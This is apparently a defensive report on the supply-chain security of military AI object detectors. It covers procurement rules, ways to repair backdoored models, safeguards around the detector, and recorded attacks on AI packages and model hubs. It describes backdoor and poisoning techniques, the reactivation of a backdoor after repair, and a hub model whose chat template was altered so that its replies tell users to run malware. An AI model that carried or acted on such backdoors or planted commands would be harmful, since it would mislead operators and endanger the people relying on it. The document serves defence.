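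Under Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should document their data and models, and release hashes of any model components they share. *JSP 936*, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, binds the ministry's staff and affects suppliers mainly through their contracts.

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, and these explicitly cover data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples. But the act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same detector for border cameras and attack drones might have to meet the requirements for the cameras but not for the drones. Operators of critical infrastructure have no such general exemption, so a civilian buyer may have stronger legal backing than an army.

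NATO's *Principles of Responsible Use*, adopted in 2021, commit members to traceable and reliable AI, with testing throughout a system's life. They are political commitments and set no minimum test score for a classifier.

None of these texts sets a maximum number of poisoned images, missed tanks or unexplained weights, so the contract has to set those limits. It should give the buyer the fine-tuning data, the right to repeat the training, and the right to refuse an update that arrives without a new record.

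### Excluding suppliers by country

A ban on models from a particular country rests on a judgement about who might want to plant a fault and who could force a publisher to do it, so it needs no evidence about the weights. The fiscal 2026 act already contains such a ban, in section 1532, which allows waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the section covers the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, its parent fund High Flyer and AI from "covered nations", a legal category that includes China. Freshfields notes that over the past decade Congress has increasingly used defence acts to remove suppliers from countries of concern.

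On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed broader restrictions on Chinese AI models. Their report followed a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* says the report's 12 recommendations include banning the models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A government order, made public in October, already bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The House report has no legal force, and its case studies concern chatbots and coding tools rather than object detectors.

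The argument for exclusion is that other checks can fail, since a hostile publisher's signature is genuine and no test is sure to find its backdoor. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) pointed out that Chinese law compels companies to give "technical support and assistance" to security authorities on request. An honest Chinese publisher could therefore come under pressure before its next release. In a letter to DoorDash, quoted in its *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), the committee acknowledges the models' lower cost and greater customisation but argues that these advantages don't remove the need for safeguards.

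Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks. The report warns that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems, and Uren replies that this is presumably true of any AI system, wherever it comes from. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, because the undetectable backdoors described earlier don't depend on the publisher's nationality, but it doesn't address the argument about motive, which matters more to an army than to a food-delivery company such as DoorDash. Uren notes that DoorDash checks model files against hashes, permits only secure file formats and treats the models' outputs as untrusted. Only the last of these might help against a backdoor that the publisher had trained into the model.

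Exclusion also fails if the buyer doesn't know the model's origin. The company behind Cursor, an American coding tool, built its proprietary model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese firm Moonshot, so a customer who looked only at the supplier's name would have thought the product was American. The company told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", Mint reports.

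The same problem arises with detectors. TNO adapted two, YOLOv3 from the University of Washington and YOLOv10 from Tsinghua University in Beijing. A developer can load YOLOv10 through a software package from Ultralytics, a company outside China, and so can't tell from the download source where the model came from. A US military buyer would need a legal opinion on whether Section 1532 covers a detector from a Chinese university.

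Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an outright ban on freely available models could conflict with the First Amendment, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Chan and another analyst consider procurement rules more workable, and an army can impose those through its contracts.

A ban on Chinese models is probably worthwhile for object detectors, because many vision backbones come from other countries. Open language models are different, since the House report says America lacks ones that match China's on price and performance. The ban should apply to every model in the lineage, including any that a contractor distilled. The buyer can partly check compliance by comparing the delivered weights with well-known Chinese releases. It should still run all the other checks on an approved supplier's model, since an intruder or a poisoned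 public photograph can corrupt those weights too.

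## Repairing a suspect model and containing its errors in use

When a model fails a check or the result leaves doubt, the buyer can reject the model, retrain it from trusted images, or try to repair it. None of these choices rules out every adversarial example or undiscovered backdoor, so the system around the detector must also limit the harm that errors cause.

### Rejecting, retraining or repairing

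Rejecting a suspect public backbone usually takes the least work. If the hash of a download doesn't match, the team can fetch a fresh copy. If the team doubts the publisher, it can use another publisher's backbone and repeat the fine-tuning, which is quick for a small image set. A new backbone doesn't help if the poison is in the fine-tuning images. The team then has to clean the images and fine-tune again from the original weights, because training the poisoned model further may leave the backdoor in place.

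Retraining every layer from scratch removes whatever the publisher put into the weights, but it takes many trusted images. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network from scratch on CIFAR-10. It reached 92 percent accuracy with the full training set but only 72 percent with a tenth of it. A backdoored network they repaired with a tenth of the images reached 91 percent. Repair therefore makes most sense for a buyer who has few clean images and no other model, for instance when a supplier's own detector is already in service.

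### How the repair methods work

The usual repair methods require the suspect weights and a small set of clean images, but not knowledge of the trigger. The simplest method is further fine-tuning, but this may hardly change the units that respond only to the trigger. Fine-pruning first deletes the units that contribute least on clean images, then fine-tunes the rest. It may also delete units the detector needs if the clean images lack something it must recognise, such as a snow-covered launcher.

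In distillation, the team fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal responses to clean images. The team hopes the original will learn the ordinary task from the copy without learning the backdoor.

Selective Amnesia, by Zhu and colleagues, is one of two newer methods that Reese and colleagues call promising in their final report on TrojAI, IARPA's backdoor programme. The method first trains the model on a few clean images with random wrong labels until it loses most of what it learned, including the backdoor. It then trains the model on correctly labelled images, which restores its performance on the ordinary task without teaching it the trigger again.

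Zhu and colleagues stop the forgetting step once accuracy falls below the lower of 60 percent and 2/C, where C is the number of classes. For ten classes the limit is 20 percent. For three classes, such as cars, trucks and tanks, it is 60 percent, far above the 33 percent expected from guessing, so a team with so few classes should probably let the model forget more.

The other method comes from Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*. Neural Collapse is the tendency of a classifier's last layer to become symmetrical late in training. If each class's weights in that layer form an arrow, the arrows end up equally long, and the angle θ between any two of them satisfies

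cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

For three classes, the arrows are 120 degrees apart. A backdoor disturbs this symmetry. On CIFAR-10, for example, the arrow for the attacker's chosen class was shorter than the rest. The repair replaces the last layer with a perfectly symmetrical one, freezes it, and fine-tunes the other layers on clean images.

### Measured effects on classifiers

Gu, Javidi and colleagues compared several repairs on backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on clean images:

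| Repair | Small network, 2,500 clean images | Small network, 500 clean images | Vision transformer, subtler attack, 2,500 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% / 89% | 95% / 89% | 100% / 97% |
| Fine-tuning | 10% / 92% | 22% / 90% | 100% / 96% |
| Distillation | 2% / 91% | 10% / 89% | 100% / 90% |
| Reconstructing the trigger and removing the response to it | 1% / 92% | 1% / 90% | 2% / 97% |
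| Neural Collapse method | 3% / 92% | 4% / 90% | 11% / 95% |

To reconstruct a trigger, the team searches for a change that makes the model misclassify many clean images, then trains the model to ignore that change. This repair worked best in these three tests but was unreliable elsewhere. After this repair, the subtler attack on the small network still succeeded 41 percent of the time on average, and the rate varied enormously between runs. The same attack almost never succeeded after repair with the Neural Collapse method.

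The Neural Collapse method also has weaknesses. When the trigger was a photo filter that greyed and blurred the whole image, clean accuracy fell from 94 to 85 percent after repair. Attack success after repair averaged 15 percent with a standard deviation of 21 points, so some runs evidently failed. A buyer who repairs a single model without knowing the trigger can't tell whether the repair worked.

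Selective Amnesia cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from about 100 percent to between 1 and 4 percent, and cost less than 2 points of accuracy. It used 5,000 clean images for the recovery step. On backdoored image classifiers from two of the TrojAI programme's test rounds, Zhu and colleagues had only 0.1 percent as many clean images as the original training set. They scored the results by fidelity:

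fidelity = (accuracy after repair − attack success after repair) / accuracy before repair

Selective Amnesia scored 89 to 90 percent and fine-pruning 71 to 73 percent. Reese and colleagues calculate the score of the same name with a different formula, so a buyer should ask for separate figures for accuracy and attack success. The clean images must also resemble those the model will process in use, which for a drone means footage from its own type of camera.

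### Detectors are harder to repair

Repair methods that work on classifiers do much worse on object detectors. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, planted backdoors in three types of detector, then tried to remove them with 500 clean everyday photographs or 100 clean traffic-sign images. The best classifier-style repair left a median attack success rate of 94.5 percent on the photographs and 65.3 percent on the signs.

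A detector makes many predictions per image, so training on the whole image dilutes the correction for any one object. One repair method, a targeted form of adversarial training, alters the pixels inside one object's box until the detector misses or mislabels the object, then trains the detector to get that object right. Median attack success fell to 16.3 percent on the photographs and 3.7 percent on the signs, while the detectors kept at least about 90 percent of their score on clean images.

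Repair worked least well against backdoors that make objects vanish, the error that matters most to a unit in a tank's path. On the photographs, these backdoors still worked 38 percent of the time after repair, compared with 13 percent for backdoors that change an object's class. On the signs, the figures were 25 and 1 percent. The method isn't designed for backdoors that make a model detect objects that aren't there. Dunnett and colleagues didn't test military images, so a buyer can't assume that 500 clean pictures of tanks would be enough.

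### Low attack success doesn't prove removal

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal without harming ordinary performance is an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored classifiers until attack success was very low. They then retrained the classifiers for five passes on about 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. For two of the leading repair methods, attack success rose again by about 82 and 85 percentage points on average. Clean models given the same retraining didn't learn the backdoor, so the repaired ones must have kept traces of it.

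The exception was a repair that used real triggered images with correct labels. Models repaired this way still resisted the backdoor after the retraining. Similarly, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports removing backdoors almost perfectly from models based on CLIP, while keeping 96 percent of clean accuracy on average, when the defender knows the attack. A buyer rarely knows the attack before acceptance, but a unit that photographs a suspicious pattern after an incident may know it, so the unit should keep those images.

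*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats an attacker who reactivates a backdoor after repair as a realistic threat to models from public hubs. Repair is therefore best used in a weapon as a stopgap while the team prepares a replacement model.

### Measures around the model

Other safeguards work whether an error comes from a backdoor, a patch or bad training. Their value depends partly on whether the models involved share a pretrained backbone:

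| Measure | If all the models share one backbone |
|---|---|
| Rejecting odd inputs | Can help if the filter knows similar attacks |
| Several models that vote | Little help, because they tend to fail together |
| Several image scales | Helps against patterns that work at only one size |
| Radar and signals data | Still help, because paint doesn't alter them |
| Tracking over time | Helps with brief errors |
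| Human confirmation | Still helps, but mainly with objects the software reports |

One of TrojAI's filters decides whether to reject a new image by comparing the network's internal response to it with the responses to 300 reference images. In a test on classifiers, the filter cut attack success to 20 percent, and accuracy on clean images was 84 percent for backdoored networks and 91 percent for networks without backdoors. A version that corrected the network's response instead of rejecting the image did better, with 7 percent attack success and 96 to 98 percent accuracy on clean images. The developers trained the filter on 288 street-sign networks, half of them with patch-triggered backdoors, so it may do worse against other triggers.

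A filter for video also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly rejected 10 percent of ordinary frames, a single camera running at 30 frames a second would produce three false rejections a second. Discarding those frames could hide real targets, and sending them all to a person would be impractical. Searching every image for a trigger also takes a lot of computation. Dunnett and colleagues say one such method for detectors needs two separate searches, each of which runs the model several times per image.

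The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, warns that models can't reliably recognise unfamiliar data. It recommends monitors that detect falling performance in use. Testers should simulate a backdoor attack and check that the monitor detects it. A monitor that tracks only average performance could easily miss a backdoor that hides one launcher.

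Voting between models works if they make different mistakes. Suppose an attack fools each of three models on 10 percent of images. If their errors are independent, it fools at least two of them on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

If all three always fail together, the figure stays at 10 percent. The aerial-photograph test by Bai and colleagues showed that noise computed on one backbone does much less damage to a model with a different one. A second model therefore adds much more protection if its backbone is different, and the buyer needs the lineage record to know whether it is.

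Changing the image scale helps even when models share a backbone. Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend separate models for vehicles of different apparent sizes, with human review when the models disagree. If that is too expensive, they suggest a single model that works on very small images of the target, which forces the enemy to build very large patches. This approach suits long-range surveillance but is less effective against a backdoor whose trigger was trained to work at many sizes.

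### Combining camera, radar and signals

A second type of sensor gives more independent evidence than a second model on the same video. A printed patch doesn't change a vehicle's radar echo or its radio traffic. Zhang and colleagues note that developers commonly treat radar images as greyscale photographs, so a radar model could start from the same backbone as the camera model. Even then, the enemy would need to make the trigger appear in the radar image.

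Signals data has weaknesses of its own. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the sampling rate of voice recordings, the accuracy of a program that identifies speakers fell from 82 to 32 percent. Lowering the rate by 10 percent was enough to reduce accuracy significantly, and a listener wouldn't notice the change. An enemy could do this without knowing anything about the model.

The rule for combining sensors also matters. Suppose that each of three sensors detects 80 percent of real targets and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of empty scenes, independently of the others:

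| Rule | Targets found | Targets found if the camera is blind | False alarms with all sensors working |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors agree | 89.6% | 64% | 0.7% |
| Any one sensor is enough | 99.2% | 96% | 14.3% |

A majority vote among sensors is vulnerable if the enemy can defeat one of them, but accepting every detection from any one sensor would give the operator too many false alarms. A sensible compromise is to point a second sensor at the same place when one sensor detects something, and to require more evidence before a strike.

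Zhang and colleagues expect that combining several types of sensor would defeat most current attacks, but they support this with a case study, not a test of a combined system. In that case, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions when the label changed.

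If a vehicle's label flickers between truck, car and building, the targeting software should keep following one object with an uncertain label. A small drone with a single camera can do this, although it can't combine data from several sensors.

### Testing RAND's 3.3-second estimate

Zhang and colleagues argue that a patch couldn't hide a moving vehicle for long. Even if it fooled the detector on 99 percent of frames, they estimate, the detector would identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to track it. At 30 frames a second, the calculation is

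30 × 0.01 = 0.3 correct frames a second, and 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 seconds

This is an average, so some waits would be longer. If the frames are independent, the probability that the detector misses the vehicle for t seconds is 0.99^(30t), or about 5 percent for ten seconds. An attack drone closing at 25 metres a second records only 36 frames in its last 30 metres, and the detector has a 70 percent chance of getting all of them wrong.

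The greater weakness is the assumption of independence, which RAND states in an endnote. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch or trigger that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. Suppose the detector gives the same answer until the view changes noticeably. The attack still succeeds on 99 percent of frames, but the waits become much longer:

| How long each answer lasts | Average time between correct detections |
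|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds |
| Half a second | 50 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 200 seconds |
| 10 seconds | About 17 minutes |

RAND's field trial suggests that errors persist across frames. The effect of its patches depended heavily on altitude, so a drone flying at a steady height could keep making the same error.

One correct frame may also be too little to start a track. To avoid tracking false alarms, a tracker might require three detections within a second. Even if the frames were independent, the chance of that in any one second would be 0.3 percent. A truck moving at 20 metres a second travels 67 metres between detections that are 3.3 seconds apart. The software could still link the two detections on an empty road, but in traffic it might pick the wrong truck.

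RAND's conclusion may still be right for an aircraft that circles for an hour and sees the vehicle from many directions. Its 99 percent figure also favours the attacker, since even the best roof decal described earlier did much worse, in simulation and at close range. But an acceptance file shouldn't list the 3.3 seconds as a safety margin. A tester should film the patched vehicle and report the longest unbroken run of misses.

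Tracking is more useful if the detector finds the vehicle before the pattern takes effect, because the software can then predict the vehicle's path through the missed frames. It can't correct a high-confidence error that persists, and if it has locked onto the wrong car, it will keep following that car.

### What human confirmation can catch

A human reviewer doesn't share the flaws of the detector's backbone, so human confirmation is a good safeguard against false targets, provided the reviewer has a clear image, enough time, and the confidence to reject the detection.

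These conditions can fail in practice. If one operator oversees four Hornets and each flags an object every ten seconds, the operator has 2.5 seconds per decision. Zhang and colleagues also warn that decoys could generate so many false alarms that the defender has to ignore the AI system.

People may also defer to the machine. In the near-boarding of a Chinese merchant ship described earlier, analysts believed a false suggestion from an AI system. The Uber car had an operator on board to take over in an emergency, but US crash investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone. These cases show that a human in the loop can fail, but not how often. Public accounts of Maven and the Hornet describe the operator's role but don't give the share of wrong suggestions that operators reject.

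A buyer can measure that share by mixing known false targets into an exercise run at the pace and image quality of real operations. The buyer should run the exercise with and without the software's labels on the screen. If reviewers catch fewer errors when they see the labels, the system could prompt them to name the object before showing its answer.

Human confirmation does much less to catch missed targets. In RAND's scenario, people can look at only a small part of the incoming data, so they review only what the software has detected. Random spot checks help only slightly. If one in 1,000 clips without a detection contains a hidden target, a reviewer must watch 2,995 such clips for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one target. It is better to start with clips where another sensor or model reported something.

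### Retraining after an attack

Once a unit has seen an attack, the developer can add images of it to the training set. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the radar contest of the Second World War, in which the side that noticed and answered a new countermeasure faster gained an advantage. They expect training people in new procedures to take weeks, even after the developer has a fix. They give no fixed time for noticing an attack, because that depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. An attack that hides vehicles may go unnoticed for a long time.

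They also say an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining against a known example is easy. This is too optimistic, because an enemy with a copy of the updated model can compute a new patch, and a crew can repaint a truck in an afternoon. Their own test, which retrained against radar reflectors, was too narrow to support the claim.

Retraining also gives the enemy another chance to poison the model, as the National Academies point out. The enemy could mark the vehicles it lets the drones film, as in the earlier example of the red star. The experiment by Min and colleagues is especially relevant to repaired models because it used 1,000 images and five passes, about the size of a quick field update. A few poisoned images in such an update could restore a backdoor that the repair had suppressed.

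The team has to repeat the acceptance checks after each update. This means checking the sources and labels of the new images, signing the new weights, and testing the converted file on the device. The test set should include the old images as well as the new attack, with results for each class, since a model that has learned to recognise striped trucks may have become worse at telling plain trucks from cars. The team also has to repeat the patch tests and any tests with known triggers, because earlier results apply to the old weights.

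Some of this can run automatically overnight, but new field trials can't. Until the trials are complete, the unit could limit the updated model to suggesting targets for human review, and keep the previous signed version ready in case it has to withdraw the update.

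## Comparing the controls with recorded incidents

Most evidence on backdoors comes from laboratories, but attackers have compromised real AI software repeatedly since 2022. In nearly every documented case, they put ordinary malware into a software package or a model repository, usually to steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone planting a backdoor in the weights of a vision model that people then used.

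### The compromised YOLO package

The incident closest to a targeting system involved the Ultralytics Python package, which developers use to download and fine-tune YOLO detectors. The package had 61 million downloads when an attacker compromised it in December 2024, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024), an investigation by the security firm HiddenLayer.

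The attacker first broke into the automated system that builds each release from the project's public code. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), published by PyPI, the public index that distributes Python packages, traces the infection to the build cache, which stores files for reuse in later builds. The security firm ReversingLabs points out that the malicious code was added after code review, so the reviewers never saw it. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 contained a few extra lines that installed a cryptocurrency miner when someone loaded a YOLO model on a Linux or Mac computer.

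One user reported that the Ultralytics package didn't match the public code, and another that the processor was running at 100 percent, according to Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*. Google's Colab service banned some users for suspected abuse. Version 8.3.41 was available for 12 hours and 24 minutes, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The maintainers hadn't properly located the problem, so the next release also contained the miner and stayed up for another hour. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that the company's founder then confirmed that both versions were compromised.

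Two clean releases followed, but on 7 December the attacker uploaded two more infected versions, this time directly to PyPI, using an old access token that nobody had revoked. One of them collected data from victims' computers and sent it to a web address whose log Schulz and colleagues could read. The address received 100 messages from Linux machines in 43 seconds, 44 of them from GitHub's automated build servers. A new release can therefore spread through other companies' build systems before anyone has looked at it.

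Ultralytics used attestations, but they could have helped in only one of the two rounds of malicious releases. Attestations correctly showed that the project's own build system had produced the first two versions, so a buyer who took a valid attestation as proof of safety would have installed a cryptocurrency miner. The last two versions had no attestations, and a rule requiring them would have kept both out. Ultralytics complained that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024) calls this complaint unfounded, and PyPI's system did work as designed.

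Schulz and colleagues found no sign that the attacker had tampered with a model file. Still, code running on a training computer can alter labels or finished weights as easily as it can mine cryptocurrency. A contractor who had fine-tuned a military detector with an infected version of the software should have compared the images and labels with their recorded hashes and repeated the training on a clean machine.

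### Malicious uploads and borrowed names

Anyone can post to a public model hub, so an attacker doesn't need to break into anything. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that ran code through the pickle format, and that others were still turning up a year later. They add that updating the software doesn't always help. The Keras library has a safe mode for loading models, but it still runs older, vulnerable code if a model file comes from an old version.

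In a more recent scan, in November 2026, a researcher named Düzgün checked 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, or about 1.5 per million, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT. The five had 2,428 downloads between them. In the campaign that Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers attached a Windows program to the end of a language model's file, where model software doesn't read, and changed the chat template so that each reply began with a command to extract and run the program. The malware ran only if the user carried out the command. The attackers didn't change the model's weights. A list of approved hashes that covered the weights but not a separate template file would miss the changed template.

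In May 2026 somebody copied the page of a genuine OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, and posted it under the name "Open-OSS". The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports HiddenLayer's finding that a script in the repository installed a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. The Safetensors format wouldn't have prevented this, because the page had instructions for users to run the script themselves. The repository reached about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but the attackers probably inflated that number to make the repository look popular.

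Counts of malicious uploads depend heavily on the definition. At the end of November, the security firm JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face pages that advertised game cheats and led visitors to malware on another site. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* adds that the group behind these pages also made at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. Düzgün's count of five isn't comparable with JFrog's count of 3,501, and neither investigation reported altered weights.

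An attacker could also register the name of a publisher's deleted account. If the hub allows this, old download addresses may start to deliver the attacker's files. None of the hub incidents above worked this way, since "Open-OSS" was a new name and OpenAI's account was never vacant. The closest parallel is the reuse of expired web domains, described earlier. Checking downloads against a hash recorded from the original file would stop this attack, but checking a signature tied to the account name might not if the new owner can sign under the same name.

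A shared package name has already caused one serious incident. According to Smith and Ingram, attackers posted a package called "torchtriton" on PyPI in late 2022. PyTorch had a component of the same name on its own server, but the standard installer gave priority to the public copy. The attackers' package collected user names, network settings and files from victims' home directories.

### The AI packages compromised in 2026

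Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. The software lets an application switch between language models from different companies. It is unrelated to object detection, but its maintainers documented both attacks in unusual detail and tightened their release process considerably between the two attacks.

In March, attackers bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded two infected versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes and the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project ran on its own code. Criminals had compromised Trivy a few days earlier. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that a researcher raised the alarm after the malware severely disrupted his computer. Its makers had apparently meant it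 to go unnoticed. Although the exposure was short, a security firm later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

LiteLLM then moved its releases to a separate private repository, signed its container images, and restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop. On 21 October its pipeline still "built, signed and published" a malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026).

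The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the project's analysis. In May, someone accidentally published a master key. The team noticed and flagged it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October, the attacker used the key to get the access token of the organisation's owner, then those of two engineers. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The malicious version had about 49,000 downloads before PyPI quarantined it, less than two hours after its release. LiteLLM's first-day account, which many news reports repeated, was partly wrong about how the theft happened.

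The signature was therefore valid, but the build records listed the wrong source repository for the container image. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the source was recorded as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the official source code for that version was clean. A program that compared the recorded source with the expected one would have rejected the image, though a person might easily overlook the extra hyphen. The check would have worked partly by luck, because an attacker with the owner's token could probably have put the malware into the real repository and produced a record with the right name.

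Other AI companies had similar incidents. In May, a campaign that infected more than 170 JavaScript packages also produced a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral, a French AI company. On 17 November, an attacker published two infected versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes code that ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework. The toolkit still worked as usual. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that three security companies caught the releases, and that PyPI removed one after 31 minutes and the other after about 8, with around 150 downloads in all.

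### Which control would have stopped each attack

The table compares two controls. Under the first, the buyer installs only files whose hashes it has already approved. Under the second, the buyer checks each new file's signer and build record against what it expects.

| Incident | What the attacker altered or faked | How it came to light | Approved hashes only | Signer and build record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
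| Ultralytics, first two releases | Package, during the build | Users saw mismatched code and overloaded processors | Stops it | Misses it |
| Ultralytics, last two releases | Package, uploaded with an old token | Build records were missing | Stops it | Stops it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Package, uploaded outside the normal process | A researcher's computer malfunctioned | Stops it | Stops it, if earlier releases had build records |
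| Fake OpenAI model, May 2026 | Publisher's name and a script | Security researchers investigated | Stops it, if the hash came from OpenAI | Stops it, if OpenAI signed the original |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Package and container image, during the build | No clear account of who noticed first | Stops it | Signature misses it, source name catches the image |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Package, apparently uploaded with stolen access | Three security firms spotted it | Stops it | Unclear |
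| Language-model files, November 2026 | End of the file and chat template | A researcher scanned the hub | Stops it, if the hash came from a trusted publisher | Stops it, if the buyer rejects unknown publishers |

Installing only files with approved hashes works best, but somebody has to approve each new version. A team that approved the Ultralytics release on the evening it appeared would have approved the miner with it. No infected package release with a known removal time stayed available for more than about twelve and a half hours, so a team that waited a week before considering any new version would have avoided all of those releases. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the team needs an exception for urgent ones. It relies on other people installing the software first and noticing a problem, which works well for a miner that overloads the processor but badly for malicious code with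 no obvious effects.

Testing the weights for backdoors would have caught none of these attacks.

### No confirmed backdoor in a vision model's weights

Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker planted a backdoor in a vision model in use or altered its weights, whether in a factory, a car or a weapon. The closest case is the backdoor described earlier, which a popular open model learned, apparently by accident, from a public collection of captioned pictures. Researchers have also planted many backdoors and altered the weights of running chatbots to show it could be done.

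The lack of recorded backdoor incidents is weaker reassurance than it sounds. People discovered the package attacks because computers slowed down or crashed, or because security firms automatically compare each new version of a package with the previous one. A backdoor with a rare trigger has no such side effects. If a backdoor made a drone miss a launcher, the unit would probably blame the weather or the camera, and an army that did identify the cause would have good reasons to keep it secret.

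Most of the recorded attackers wanted passwords, computing time or cryptocurrency, and thieves can't profit from a detector that overlooks tanks. An intelligence service might value such a detector highly but would use it sparingly. The criminal cases are therefore a poor guide to how often states try to sabotage targeting classifiers.

A large survey of public vision models would provide only limited evidence that backdoors are rare. If a perfect test of 1,000 randomly chosen models found none, the share of models with backdoors could still be as high as 0.3 percent, by the formula used earlier for field trials. Real tests also miss some backdoors, and an attacker would pick a popular backbone rather than a random one.

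### How widely people use the controls

Good figures on model signing are scarce. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says its signing format now works on major hubs, naming Nvidia's NGC and Google's Kaggle, although it describes the Kaggle version as a prototype. It doesn't mention Hugging Face or give the share of models that are signed. The 2026 studies discussed earlier suggest that this share is low and that records of how the files were made are usually incomplete.

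It's even less clear how many users verify a signature when there is one. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub checks the signature and displays the word "signed" on the model's page. This is convenient but doesn't protect users if an intruder controls the hub, and OpenSSF expects users who want more protection to run the verification program themselves. Ordinary software isn't far ahead. At the time of the Ultralytics attack, PyPI was still waiting for installers to check attestations automatically. A military buyer should assume that its contractors don't verify anything unless the contract requires it and someone inspects the logs.

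File scanners are more common, because hubs run them on uploads. These investigations don't provide a reliable error rate for them, but the Ultralytics case shows one way they go wrong. After the attack, users noticed that two scanners, Picklescan and Guardian, had flagged several of the company's YOLO models as malicious. Schulz and colleagues examined the warnings and concluded that both scanners were reacting to a harmless function call that the models need in order to load. A developer of military detectors is quite likely to download these files, and may learn to ignore the warnings.

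If a scanner wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the 3.27 million repositories in Düzgün's survey, it would raise about 3,270 false alarms for five real finds. A buyer with a dozen candidate models would get far fewer warnings and could investigate every one.

Scanners are also third-party software. LiteLLM installed one to make its releases safer, and the attackers probably got in through it. The team that checks downloaded weights should run its scanner on a computer that holds no passwords or signing keys.

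### Do the controls reduce attacks?

No published study seems to compare attack rates or losses between organisations that check the provenance of their models and those that don't. Such a study would be difficult because so few attacks on models are known. Organisations that check provenance probably take other precautions too, so it would be hard to tell how much the checks themselves helped.

The LiteLLM attacks come closest to a comparison, because users of the same product had different protection on the same day. In March, people who installed the package without specifying a version during those 40 minutes got the malware. Customers who ran the official container image did not, because its makers had fixed the version of every component. In October that image was infected, but enterprise customers who used the company's private registry were unaffected. Fixed versions and a separate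 source of supply clearly protected those users. The two attacks can't be used to estimate how much these measures reduce risk over a year, and nobody assigned customers to these groups at random.

LiteLLM's history also allows a rough comparison of attacks before and after the new controls. The first attacker apparently needed one maintainer's account, while the second needed a forgotten key, three people's tokens and a rule that happened to be relaxed that week. The new controls made the second attack harder but did not prevent it.

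Incident counts tend to understate how much signing achieves, because attacks that a signature check blocks are seldom reported. In most public cases, nobody checked the signature or the attacker controlled the signing process.

Evidence from ordinary software applies well to some parts of the problem. Weights files and Python packages pass through the same accounts, build servers and hubs, so stolen tokens and lookalike names threaten both, and checking hashes helps protect both. The evidence also applies directly to the dozens of packages that a team installs when it fine-tunes a detector.

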